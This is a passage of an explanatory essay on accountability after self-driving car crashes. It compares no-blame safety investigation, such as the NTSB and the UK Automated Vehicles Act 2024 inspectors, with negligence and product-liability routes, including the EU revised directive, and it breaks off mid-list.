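# Accountability for self-driving car accidents through open investigation and system improvement

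## What can go wrong in a self-driving car, and who may have to answer for it

A self-driving car is a car in which sensors and computers do some or all of the driving. Two kinds of system do this. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is on. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human has to supervise it at all times. People call both "self-driving" in everyday speech, but SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard from which regulators take much of their vocabulary, lists the term as deprecated. People have died in crashes involving each kind of system.

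People can ask the driver what happened after an ordinary crash, but a self-driving car may have no driver, or only one who was watching it drive itself. Much of the explanation is in software and recorded data. Accountability here means the duty to explain what happened and answer for it, whether or not punishment or payment follows.

### How the car drives, and how each step can fail

A self-driving car works in steps, each relying on the one before. Sensors (cameras, and on many cars radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) collect data about the road. Recognition software identifies objects in the data, such as a cyclist, a cone or a lane line. Prediction software estimates where the moving objects will be in the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and the brakes and steering carry out the plan. Some makers now train one large neural network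 to do several of these jobs together, which makes the steps harder to tell apart, although the system still has to do them all.

Sensing fails when fog, glare or dirt obscures the view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began examining this problem in October 2024 in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The agency suspects that the software does not detect when the cameras' view has degraded, and so does not warn the driver in time. It counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of those, according to the filing quoted in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026), the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In July 2026 the agency still described the problem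 as a potential failure.

In April 2026, cars run by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. In May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo then recalled 3,871 driving systems (a recall is the formal repair of a safety defect, and for these cars it usually means new software). Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was that the cars had failed to recognise the zones "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a recognition fault and the second is a planning fault, so Waymo did not attribute the problem to a single stage of the driving system, even though it had all the data.

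Prediction failed in a stranger case in December 2023, when a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car did the same. Nobody was hurt. Two human drivers would have been unlikely to make the same odd mistake within minutes of each other, but cars that run the same software can easily do so. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that it had updated the software in all 444 affected systems by January 2024.

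Planning can fail even when the earlier stages have worked. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 systems under NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

For the last link, SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left whenever it brakes. With driver assistance, the human has to notice the drift and correct it. A driverless car has to detect the drift, correct it and bring itself to a safe stop. So the same broken part raises different questions afterwards, depending on how much of the driving the human had handed to the car.

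### Supervised, able to hand back, and driverless

SAE's standard defines levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, in terms of the driving task. This task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. At Level 0, the human does the whole task. Levels 1 to 5 fall into three groups.

At Levels 1 and 2, a driver supervises the system. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a driver-supervised system in selected Californian cities from December 2026 that can cover a journey from point to point. The person in the driver's seat still counts as the driver throughout the journey.

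At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task, and the user may stop watching the road but must take over when the system requests it. SAE compares the user to a person who hears a fire alarm without having been listening for it. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. In British law, the user is called the user-in-charge and the request is called a transition demand. Mercedes-Benz withdrew its Level 3 system for freeway traffic jams in January 2026.

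Cars at Levels 4 and 5 need no driver. If something breaks, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves only within set limits. A Level 5 car would work wherever a human could drive, and nobody has built one.

Two points in the standard bear directly on blame. First, the level of automation applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same person can be a driver on a side street and a passenger on the freeway minutes later. Second, the system's design determines a person's role, whatever the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while driver assistance is on is still the driver and is neglecting their duty to watch it.

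The grouping also determines which rules the manufacturer must follow. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, monitor it after deployment and equip the car to store safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover driver assistance, although millions of cars have it, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

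### Operating conditions

A system's operating conditions, known in the trade as its operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which its maker designed it. They can be very narrow. SAE's examples include a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

The limits of a system's operating conditions are less clear in practice than in the definition, because rain can start or the paint on the road can wear thin. SAE gives the example of a system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are missing for a short stretch, the system can continue for a while with the help of a digital map and the car in front, but if they stay hidden it has to hand control back to the user. Somebody has to decide in advance how long the system may continue without the lines, and that is a design decision like any other.

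A company that owns its fleet can change its cars' operating limits overnight. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo barred its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood, while its engineers kept working on a permanent fix. A maker that sells cars to the public has less control, because the buyer often chooses when to switch the system on. Unusual deployment means using the car outside its operating conditions, or in a way the maker warned against or could not readily foresee.

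### Who may have contributed

Designers choose the training data, write the software and decide how much testing is enough. Suppliers provide the sensors, brakes, maps and data, and some may not know where their products end up. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a database of more than 100,000 pictures of road signs, many with wrong labels. Its curators never meant it for safety-critical work. Engineers train a car on it without checking every label, because there are too many pictures to check by hand, and the car later misses a stop sign. The curators helped to cause the accident, but any blame seems to belong more to the engineers who picked an unsuitable source.

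Once the car is on the road, the company running the fleet has to maintain it, dispatch it and deal with emergencies. The company may also employ remote assistants, who advise a driverless car from a distance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops in front of a large object, and an assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. An assistant who was wrong about the bag could contribute to a crash without steering or braking. Test cars often carry a safety driver, whose job is to step in. Owners decide where and when to use a privately owned car. Other road users can also contribute to a crash. The tow truck in Phoenix, for example, was going straight ahead in a turning lane.

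Regulators may also have to answer for what they fail to require. Ryan Conmy and colleagues sorted the official findings on a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and traced causes to the safety driver, the company, the pedestrian and the lack of state and federal oversight. They connect this spread of causes to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which is that when many people shape an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it.

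### Four meanings of "responsible"

A hypothetical crash helps to separate the questions. Ruth owns a car with a Level 3 system that its maker designed for freeways in clear weather. She switches it on in thin fog, and the system starts. The maker's engineers recently relaxed its visibility check because customers complained of needless requests to take over. The fog thickens, and a van has stopped in the lane ahead with its lights off. The takeover request sounds one second before the car hits the van, and the van's driver breaks an arm.

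In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of "responsibility".

Something is causally responsible for a result if it is a cause of it, even if it isn't the main one. The suggested test is whether it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Ruth's decision, the relaxed check, the unlit van, the software and the fog all meet this test, though nobody would blame the fog.

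Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The engineers had to make sure that the relaxed check was still safe. Ruth had to keep to clear weather and take over on request, and the van's driver had to make the van visible. But a role can itself be unfair. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Nobody can reliably take over a car in one second. Engineers told both to reduce complaints and to keep the check strict have conflicting duties, and someone above them created that conflict.

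Moral responsibility requires more. The person must have helped cause the harm, been able to act otherwise, and been able to foresee the result. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. Ruth could have acted otherwise by driving herself. Whether she could have foreseen the danger depends largely on what the maker had told her about fog and how she interpreted the system starting without a warning. A manager who had seen the relaxed check fail in fog tests and released it anyway would meet every condition. The car meets none of the moral conditions, since on this account a machine cannot choose to act differently.

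Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay for harm or face a penalty. A party can be liable without being to blame. Under strict product liability, for example, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective car even if every engineer took proper care.

Causing harm is necessary for moral responsibility and, in general, for liability, but it is never enough for blame. A list of an accident's causes therefore does not establish who is to blame, though in practice people take it that way. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that investigators of hospital incidents should avoid the word "cause" altogether, but they think the worry about implying blame is overdone.

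### Four inquiries into one crash

Safety investigators, who in the United States work for the National Transportation Safety Board, would ask why Ruth's car hit the van and how to prevent another crash like it. They would give no opinion on fault, because theirs is a no-blame investigation. They could trace the events behind the crash back to the customers' complaints, and make recommendations to the maker, the regulator or anyone else able to act on them.

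Defect investigators focus less on Ruth than on how many cars carry the same visibility check, how often it has failed, and whether the fault is serious enough for a recall. NHTSA does this work in stages, from a preliminary evaluation to a fuller engineering analysis. The Tesla inquiry reached the second stage in March 2026. The agency wanted to know, among other things, which cars had received updated software for detecting poor visibility and which could receive it. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) required more information from Tesla.

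A prosecutor has to name a defendant and show that this person or company did something the criminal law forbids, in most cases with intention, knowledge or recklessness. The manager who ignored the fog tests would therefore be at greater risk of prosecution than an engineer who made an honest mistake. Some regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind.

In the civil suit, the van's driver seeks compensation for the broken arm. To win a negligence claim against Ruth, the driver must show that Ruth owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the duty covers. The driver could also sue the maker, arguing that the car was defective. The van's missing lights would reduce the award under comparative fault, a rule that divides damages according to each side's percentage of fault. The parties may also settle privately, in which case the driver gets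 the money and no court establishes why the car took so long to react.

There are three main views of what should happen after a crash like this one. The first is that the people who designed and ran the car should have to find out why it failed, explain the failure openly and repair the system. The second is that the company should be legally responsible, and pay for the harm or face a penalty. The third is that someone who uses the car in unusual conditions, as Ruth did in the fog, should share the responsibility.

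## The case for investigating without assigning blame

Aviation has long separated finding out why an aircraft crashed from deciding who should pay for it or go to prison. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, first adopted international rules for investigations in 1951, as Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the current text, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The reason is largely practical. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault that brings one down can soon bring down another, while a trial may take years. Investigators need the facts quickly, and the pilots, mechanics and engineers who know them often have the most to lose by talking. Air accident investigators hold that these people talk more freely when nobody will use their words against them,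 but that claim needs separate evidence.

Britain has separate branches for investigating air, marine and rail accidents, and none of them assigns blame. RAIB (2026), the rail branch, says its sole purpose is to prevent future accidents and make the railway safer. The most relevant similarity between self-driving cars and aircraft is that a whole fleet runs the same software.

### Why blame tends to stop too early

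Someone looking for a person to blame usually starts with the last person who could have prevented the crash. That person's mistake came shortly before the crash, and it is easy to describe and comparatively easy to prove. Proving it gives a prosecutor enough for a conviction and an insurer enough to settle the claim, so neither has much reason to keep investigating.

A person's mistake may have been likely long before they made it. The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the slips and violations of the people directly at work, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators have left in a system, sometimes years earlier. Punishing the person who made the mistake leaves the latent conditions in place, and the next person in the same job may well do the same thing.

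In the hypothetical crash in the fog, an insurer could stop after examining Ruth's role. A safety investigator would also examine the relaxed visibility check, which matters to everyone else who owns the same car.

The pedestrian's death in Tempe shows the same difference. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver of its test car, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also listed the driver's inattention first in its probable cause statement. It then cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to address the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that seldom errs. Uber could act on each of these failings, and prosecutors did not need to establish any of them to convict the driver.

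Blame does not have to stop with the last person to err, however. A jury can blame a company, and a lawyer who wants a large award has good reason to look for a bad decision at head office. The argument is that blame tends to settle on the last person, and it is strongest when there is an obvious individual to blame, such as a safety driver or the owner of a car with driver assistance. A driverless taxi has no such person on board, so the last person to err is often someone outside it.

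### When the other driver was at fault

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for almost 30 years, argues that safety statistics for driverless taxis should include crashes the taxi did not cause. Some supporters of driverless taxis want to leave those crashes out. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder and more suddenly than people expect. Human drivers keep running into the back of it, and they are at fault each time. If this robotaxi has twice as many crashes as a human driver would, twice as many people get hurt.

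Koopman also describes a real crash in which a robotaxi turned in front of an oncoming car that was speeding. The car hit the robotaxi side-on, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company argued that the crash should not count against the robotaxi because the other driver was mostly at fault. Koopman replies that the turn was still a bad decision, and that being able to blame someone else did not make the robotaxi's passengers any safer. Another example is the pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix. Waymo described the pickup as improperly towed, but later recalled the software.

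A good driver avoids crashes that would have been other people's fault, by leaving room for a speeding car or slowing down near a strange load. A company that leaves such crashes out of its main safety figure has less reason to build cars that drive defensively. Koopman thinks insurance does little to correct this, because a manufacturer can pay somewhat higher premiums and still make money.

Someone has to decide who was at fault, and for a recent crash that is often the company, which holds the data and has a strong incentive to interpret it in its own favor. Courts take years, and settlements usually contain no admission, so a company can pay to leave the question of fault unresolved. Koopman would trust a company's account of fault only after a qualified, independent review, and no system exists for doing such reviews routinely.

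Koopman prefers deaths per mile as the main statistic, regardless of who was at fault. Each death is divided equally among the vehicles in the crash, so one death in a three-vehicle crash adds a third of a death to the robotaxi's total. This can look unfair in a single case, but the shares add up to the number of people who died. By this method, Waymo's total was 0.47 of a death, from two crashes, at roughly 100 million miles. Koopman considered that far too little data for confidence about the long-term rate. Because deaths are so rare, waiting for them is a slow way to learn, which is a reason to study minor crashes and near misses as well.

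Koopman's essay is mainly about statistics, but it implies that if investigators examined only crashes that were the robotaxi's fault, they would never look at a robotaxi that brakes too hard without being to blame. Koopman still thinks a second measure, of crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault, would be useful if someone could devise an objective way to assign fault. Koopman also thinks robotaxis should not often drive negligently, even if total harm goes down.

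### Who should investigate

The roboticist Alan Winfield imagined two versions of the same accident in Robohub's *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* (2016). In both, a driverless car kills a teenage girl cycling on what appears to be a cycle path.

In one version, the traffic police cannot interpret the car's data and ask the manufacturer for help. The manufacturer's team arrives quickly because the car has already reported the crash to the company. Several weeks later, the company announces that the software could not cope with an "unexpected situation" and that an upgrade has solved the problem. It accepts liability and compensates the family, but it will not give the authorities the technical details, which it regards as its intellectual property.

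In the other version, the police call an independent branch of specialist investigators. The manufacturer must assist them and give them unlimited access to technical data, and the car's logs are in a standard format they can read with their own tools. Within days, the investigators explain the fault at a press conference. They require a recall and check the new software before the company installs it. They also ask every other manufacturer to look for the same fault and report back.

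In the unhappy version, the company has admitted liability, paid and changed the software, which is much of what a court could ask of it. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the change works, and other manufacturers have learned nothing. Winfield's argument is therefore more about independence and openness than about the absence of blame. It is also meant to help the industry, because Winfield expects driverless cars to save lives and fears that a badly handled death would turn the public against them.

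*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a report for the British Department for Transport, takes a similar position and proposes three separate inquiries. The police would look for offences by human drivers. A regulator would check whether the company had met its safety requirements, and could penalise it. An independent authority would investigate without blame and share the lessons. Arnold and Perren expected the manufacturer to do much of the detailed work on causes in the regulator's inquiry, which makes the independent authority more important as a check. They recommended that the authority at first investigate every collision of a car at Level 3 or above, then turn to patterns across many incidents once there was more data. One of their reasons is that a software update can prevent a repeat of a crash or introduce a new danger, and a company needs to know why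 the crash happened to write a good update.

Even independent investigators depend on the company's engineers, who understand the system best. Under its party system, the NTSB invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the operator or a trade union, to join an investigation. Their specialists help the Board's staff examine the evidence and establish the facts. They work under the Board's direction and may not release information about the investigation without its approval. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming compensation cannot take part. The Board writes the analysis itself, although each party may submit proposed conclusions. In April 2018 the Board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

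The arrangement gives investigators expertise that they could not easily hire. It also lets the company whose product crashed take part in the investigation, while the victim's family is excluded. The Board limits the company's advantage by controlling the analysis, but some of it remains because the company's engineers may be the only people who can explain parts of the data.

A federal statute prohibits using any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. The Board applies this to the report that contains its findings and its statement of probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports, which lawyers can use in court. So a plaintiff can show the jury when the car detected a pedestrian, but cannot tell it what the Board concluded from that. The rule is meant to keep the investigation from becoming preparation for the lawsuit. The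 drawback is that a jury may have to rely on rival paid experts to work out what an impartial body has already determined.

### The British inspectors

Part 3, Chapter 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who would do this work in Great Britain. Under section 61, their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles, meaning those that the government has approved as able to drive themselves safely and legally. Establishing blame or liability for a particular incident is no part of that purpose. (The same Act would also give the user-in-charge some immunity from prosecution.)

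Under section 62, an inspector may investigate an incident if it arises out of the presence of an authorised vehicle on a road and harms, or could have harmed, a person or property. This includes near misses and some incidents off the road, such as a failure in a depot that could lead to an incident on the road. The vehicle need not be at fault. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, gives the examples of a misread sensor, a vehicle fire and a passenger's whiplash without any collision. An inspector could also investigate whenever a car ran into the back of Koopman's robotaxi or only just stopped in time.

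The inspectors would have strong powers. Section 63 lets them require any person to hand over information or objects, and forbid anyone to touch or alter something. That covers suppliers and software contractors as well as the manufacturer. Section 64 lets them enter and search premises, operate computers to get information, and require people there to help them understand it. They may take something away only if copying it would not be enough. They normally need a warrant, except when waiting for one would undermine the investigation, and they may use force only with a police officer present. Under section 66, someone who obstructs them, lies to them or refuses a requirement without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. The Department for Transport expects inspectors to rely on cooperation and use compulsion as a last resort.

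Section 67 puts finding causes ahead of finding a culprit when it comes to interviews. If the police are investigating the same incident, an inspector may insist on interviewing a witness before anyone else does, even if the witness is a suspect. In the fog case, an inspector could speak to the manager who released the relaxed check before a detective did, while the manager's memory was fresh and before any questions about guilt.

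Section 73 restricts how the manager's answers can be used. An inspector who discloses information from an investigation, or uses it for another purpose, commits an offence unless the law authorises it, and so does anyone who receives the information from the inspector and does the same. The maximum penalty is again two years in prison. But ministers may make regulations that allow disclosure or determine whether a court may hear the evidence. The Act gives people stronger protection in the separate regulator's inquiries. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, prosecutors generally cannot use a statement that someone gave in response to the regulator's formal notice as evidence against that person. The inspectors' chapter has no matching rule, so the manager would have to rely on the regulations for that protection.

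An inspector's report goes to the Secretary of State for Transport. Section 68 allows it to include findings from which a reader could infer blame, as long as the inspector gives no opinion on blame. An inspector could write that the manager had seen the check fail in fog tests and had released it anyway, but could not add that the manager was at fault. This rule is sensible, because an inspector who had to omit every fact that reflected badly on somebody could explain very few crashes. The Act has no fixed equivalent of the American bar on using reports in damages suits. It leaves ministers to decide by regulation whether courts may use the reports and whether inspectors must publish them.

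Unlike Winfield's imagined branch, the British inspectors could not order a recall or approve an update. They would make recommendations to companies, the police or the government, none of which would be bound to follow them. The regulator, by contrast, could suspend a car's authorisation or order a company to act. The Department for Transport plans a "firewall" between the inspectors and the regulator, so that the regulator could not obtain the inspectors' evidence and would have to collect its own. This should reassure nervous engineers, but the regulator might have to rediscover a fault that the inspectors had already found.

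### What is in force in December 2026

None of these powers appears to be available yet. Each part of the scheme starts only on a day the Secretary of State appoints, and the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 12 June 2026, marks sections 62 to 77 as not in force. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

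The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the inspectors between December 2025 and March 2026. It asked what they could learn from other industries, how to obtain evidence held abroad, how long to keep it, and whether an outside body should review their decisions. It left many practical questions for a later consultation. The government had not responded by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

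Passenger services are moving faster. Regulations allowing the government to issue permits for them took effect on 15 May 2026, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies hoped to launch in the capital before the end of the year. The inspectors' powers depend on authorisation, which is different from a permit, so the police would investigate a crash in an early service, as they do most road crashes now. Arnold and Perren noted that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had treated an independent investigating body as a precondition for putting the cars on the road.

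Near misses could go unrecorded in the meantime. In *Road Traffic Offences*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Lightwood (2026) confirmed that the department kept no specific record of near misses in trials.

The scheme also leaves out driver assistance, because a car that needs constant supervision cannot be an authorised automated vehicle. A wider investigation branch for all road crashes could have covered it. The government announced one in 2022, but Opperman (2024), in *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport*, told the Victims' Commissioner that the department would not go ahead with it and would keep only the provisions for automated vehicles. In its *Road Safety Strategy* of January 2026, the government revived the branch in a different form, to look for risks in large sets of data. In a ministerial answer that June, *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, Greenwood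 (2026) said its operating model was still undecided. Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety* describes a focus on patterns of collisions rather than individual ones. The branch might therefore include a fatal crash involving driver assistance in its data without examining the car.

### Inspectors who answer to a minister

Critics can reasonably doubt the inspectors' independence. Under section 60 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, they are civil servants, and the Secretary of State appoints them and sets their terms. The same minister decides which cars to authorise. An inspector might find that the department had approved a car it should have rejected, and would then have to report this to the minister responsible for the approval. The NTSB, by contrast, is outside the US Department of Transportation.

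The government replies that the air, marine and rail branches are also part of the Department for Transport and operate independently. It has promised regulations to give the new inspectors the independence they need. Under the Act, an inspector takes direction from a more senior inspector, but the minister can make regulations about how inspectors do their work.

The existing branches show that investigators can work independently inside a ministry, but they are less reassuring about a new body whose rules nobody has written. The department's question about outside review does not settle the matter either, because it concerns whether inspectors might misuse their powers rather than whether ministers might pressure them. A legal duty to publish every report and the minister's response to each recommendation would probably protect inspectors more than a change of employer, because a minister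 would find it much harder to suppress an awkward finding that everyone could read.

### What victims can expect

The Department for Transport says the inspectors' work would provide a form of accountability by shifting attention from individual culpability to the whole system. A parent who has lost a child may take this to mean that no particular person will have to answer, and may see a report that gives no opinion on fault as letting everyone off.

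Supporters reply that the inspectors would not replace other forms of accountability. The police can still investigate a crime, the victim can still sue, and the regulator would have a duty to investigate incidents that might call for a penalty. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State could fine the company or issue a redress notice, which can require it to compensate road users for their losses. A victim could then recover that compensation as a civil debt. A no-blame investigation would add an explanation, which a settlement or a guilty plea often fails to give. In Winfield's first story, the family receives an admission of liability and a payment but does not find out why the girl died.

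This is a good reply, but it depends on those other routes working well. The sections on fines and redress notices also have no start date yet. A cyclist with moderate injuries may find no lawyer willing to take on a large company for a small award, a problem Koopman raises with court findings of fault. If regulations kept the inspectors' report out of court, that cyclist could read an official account of what went wrong with the car and still have to pay an expert to prove it again.

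Many victims would not get a full investigation. RAIB received 488 notifications in 2025 and opened full investigations into 16 of them. The reports it published that year took 11.7 months on average, compared with a few days in Winfield's story. Inspectors of automated vehicles might begin with fewer incidents and more data, but they too would choose cases for what other people could learn from them. That is the right way to choose if the aim is to prevent future crashes, and it means that inspectors cannot choose cases based on a victim's need for an answer.

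## The case for holding companies legally responsible

Victims who get an official explanation still have hospital bills and lost wages. Supporters of legal responsibility think a company whose car hurts someone should have to pay or face a penalty, however good its explanation is.

### Payment, care and documents

Someone hit by a driverless taxi on a crossing has usually done nothing wrong, and improving the software afterwards does not pay their medical bills. The need to compensate such people is the first of four reasons the law professor David Vladeck gave for strict liability, under which a company pays without anyone having to prove fault. Second, the company can absorb the cost or spread it across its customers through prices, which an injured person cannot do. Third, strict liability avoids a long, expensive legal fight over fault that may be impossible to establish. Fourth, a predictable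 rule might encourage innovation better than an unpredictable one. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) quotes all four reasons.

Paying for accidents should also make companies more careful. Suppose a fault will injure five people over the life of a fleet, at a cost of $1 million each, and the company could fix it for $2 million. If the company expects to pay the full $5 million, it saves money by fixing the fault, but if it expects only one of the five to win a claim, it would pay $1 million and save money by leaving the fault in place. The argument therefore depends on injured people being able to bring and win claims. Courts have decided too few cases about driverless cars to show how strong the effect is.

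The other argument is that lawsuits uncover evidence. In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath before trial, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. A company writing its own account of a crash is unlikely to volunteer an email in which an engineer predicted it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, the plaintiffs obtained crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Safety investigators can also compel evidence, but they investigate few crashes, whereas anyone with a plausible claim and a willing lawyer can sue.

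### What a negligence claim has to show

Imagine that Tomas is carrying a mattress on his shoulder over a crossing at dusk when a driverless taxi hits him and breaks his hip. Its cameras had him in view for four seconds, but it braked only in the last half-second. One large neural network, trained on recordings of human driving, does most of the driving. Nobody wrote a rule about mattresses, and no engineer can point to a faulty line of code. Eight months earlier, however, the company's testers had simulated people carrying large objects, and the car had reacted late in 3 of 40 tests. A manager postponed retraining the network until after the taxis launched in a new city.

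An ordinary negligence claim against the company is about what its people did before the crash. Tomas can easily establish that the company owed him a duty of care. It is harder to show that the company took too little care in building, testing or running the taxi, because negligence usually requires the harm to have been foreseeable, and developers do not directly control how a complex system will respond to something new. Smart and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Its designers may not have considered that people sleep on floor mats.

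Smart and colleagues suggest looking for four failures that people could have avoided even if they could not have predicted the particular accident. The sensing software may not have recognised a person under a mattress. The engineers may have turned "avoid pedestrians" into software that worked only for people with a clear outline. The testers may have left out people carrying things, or ignored the results. Or the developer may not have warned the taxi operator about the weakness. Smart and colleagues intend this to help with fault-based claims, but also find the case for strict liability compelling in some contexts.

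Tomas has a good claim if his lawyers get the test results, and a much weaker one if they don't. He also has to prove causation. The company can argue that a retrained network might have made the same mistake, and it may be hard to prove otherwise without retraining the network and replaying the crash.

### Judging the computer as a driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, propose a legal fiction called the computer driver, which would let Tomas avoid most of this. A court or jury would ask whether the taxi drove with at least the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. If not, it drove negligently, and the manufacturer would be legally responsible. Tomas would need the video more than the test results. His legs were visible below the mattress, and an attentive driver would have slowed down.

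This would make small claims much more practical, because few lawyers would hire an expert on neural networks for a claim about a broken wrist. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, would keep product liability for its usual role but not make it the only remedy for everyday crashes. Another reason is specific to the United States, where the states regulate drivers and the federal government regulates vehicle equipment. When equipment replaces the driver, decisions about liability could shift to the federal government. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that treating the computer as a driver would leave those decisions with the states.

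The test applies to each crash, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its fleet is safer than human drivers on average. Likewise, a person who has driven safely for thirty years is still negligent if they run a red light. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a similar standard, requiring safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers would use those principles to decide which vehicles to authorise, but a court would not have to use them to decide who gets compensation.

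The outcome of a case can depend on what the hypothetical human driver used for comparison was doing before the danger appeared. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, one could ask whether a human could have braked as quickly. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies Koopman's standard and asks instead whether the car was already driving cautiously enough, given the double-parked vehicles, the crossing guard and the children in view. A careful driver would slow down before any child ran out, so a company could lose the case even if its car reacted faster than a human would.

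Shared control makes the comparison harder, because a company can blame the human who was supposed to supervise. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose separate rules for testing, autonomous, supervised and conventional driving, to keep companies from using confusion about who was responsible to defeat deserving claims.

The computer-driver test has two drawbacks. First, its human standard could excuse a crash in the dark that no human could have avoided, even if the car's lidar had detected the pedestrian in time. Second, the test is cheap to apply because nobody has to establish why the car failed, but this also limits what anyone learns from it. A jury could award Tomas his money without hearing why the network reacted late, and unless the company investigated anyway, the next person carrying a mattress would be no safer.

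### Proving that the car was defective

A product liability claim is about the car itself rather than how it drove on one occasion. American law recognises three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means that the taxi differed from its intended design, which is unlikely if every taxi runs the same network. A claim for failure to warn is little help to a pedestrian, because pedestrians don't see the car's manual. The remaining kind is a design defect, for which many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

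Tomas's expert might suggest a network trained on more people carrying large objects, or a lower speed limit at dusk. The lower speed is easier to prove, since anyone can calculate the stopping distance. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations nobody meant to alter, so the company could reply that the proposed network would have been worse in other situations. The most convincing alternative would be the company's own improved software, but under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the original was defective. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make repairs, but it may also keep the jury from seeing the best evidence of what the company should have done.

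### Europe's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes this kind of claim easier. It counts software as a product and covers both driver assistance and automated driving systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The victim does not have to prove fault.

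Under Article 9, Tomas would first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court would then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what was necessary and proportionate. The court could protect trade secrets. It could also require the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence consists of sensor logs and neural network settings. The company could also ask for evidence from Tomas if it showed a need for it.

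Article 10 still requires Tomas to prove a defect, his injury and the link between them, but it allows the court to presume some of this:

- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence. It must do the same if the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the injury.
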